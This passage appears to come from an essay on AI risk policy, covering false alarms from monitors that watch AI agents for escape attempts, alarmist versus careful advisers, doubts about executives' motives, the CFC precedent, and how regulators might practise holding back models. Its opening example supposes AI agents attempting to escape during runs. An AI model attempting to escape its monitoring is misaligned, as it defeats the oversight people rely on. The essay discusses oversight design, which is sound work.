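Precautions can produce far more false alarms than real ones. OpenAI's guidelines recommend live monitors that miss very little and automatic pauses when nobody responds to a serious alert. Suppose 10 of 100,000 agent runs involve an escape attempt, and a monitor catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms and 10 real ones. Staff who find nothing 99 times out of 100 will be tempted to stop looking, so a developer needs a second, more accurate check before interrupting anyone's work.

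Advocates who overstate the danger cause a similar problem. Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous. A careful adviser warns about 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones, so a model she warns about has a 50% chance of being dangerous. An alarmist warns about every dangerous model and 80% of the safe ones, so a model he warns about has only a 12% chance. If leaders stop a model only when the chance of danger is above 30%, they will act on the careful adviser's warnings and ignore the alarmist's. The alarmist's warnings then prevent nothing, even though they cover every dangerous model.

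Leaders may also suspect the motives of people who warn them. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) describes a cynical theory that AI executives exaggerate risks to present themselves as the only people who can manage them. *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports a rise in share price that fits this theory, but investors may have been reacting to something else. The theory is more convincing when an executive asks for rules that would burden only competitors, whereas Amodei's proposals would also restrict his own company, Anthropic.

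It is also hard to tell a false alarm from a warning that worked. If a company pauses, fixes a flaw and has no accident, critics can say there was never any danger. Advocates can partly protect themselves by giving probabilities and saying in advance what would make them withdraw a warning. Punishing specialists for every warning that doesn't come true would mostly teach them to stay quiet.

### Acting before anyone is hurt

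Governments have sometimes acted on a technical prediction. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. But sprays had cheap substitutes. Governments agreed on broad international limits only in 1987, after the hole was discovered.

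For AI, convincing evidence would be a government holding back a finished model because of a test result, before the model had hurt anyone and when no recent accident had made the decision popular. The delay would have to be expensive enough for the developer to object. The government should also have published the rule before the test, so that it couldn't adjust the standard to suit the politics, and it should allow the model's release if better evidence showed the finding was wrong. Amodei's proposed law would give officials the power to do this, but they would still have to use it.

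Officials could practise before they had the power to hold back a model. A regulator could show them the evidence developers had before releasing earlier models, with the names removed, and ask which models they would have held back. The set should include some models that later caused trouble and some that didn't. If officials held back both kinds equally often, their agency wouldn't yet be ready to decide about a superintelligence.
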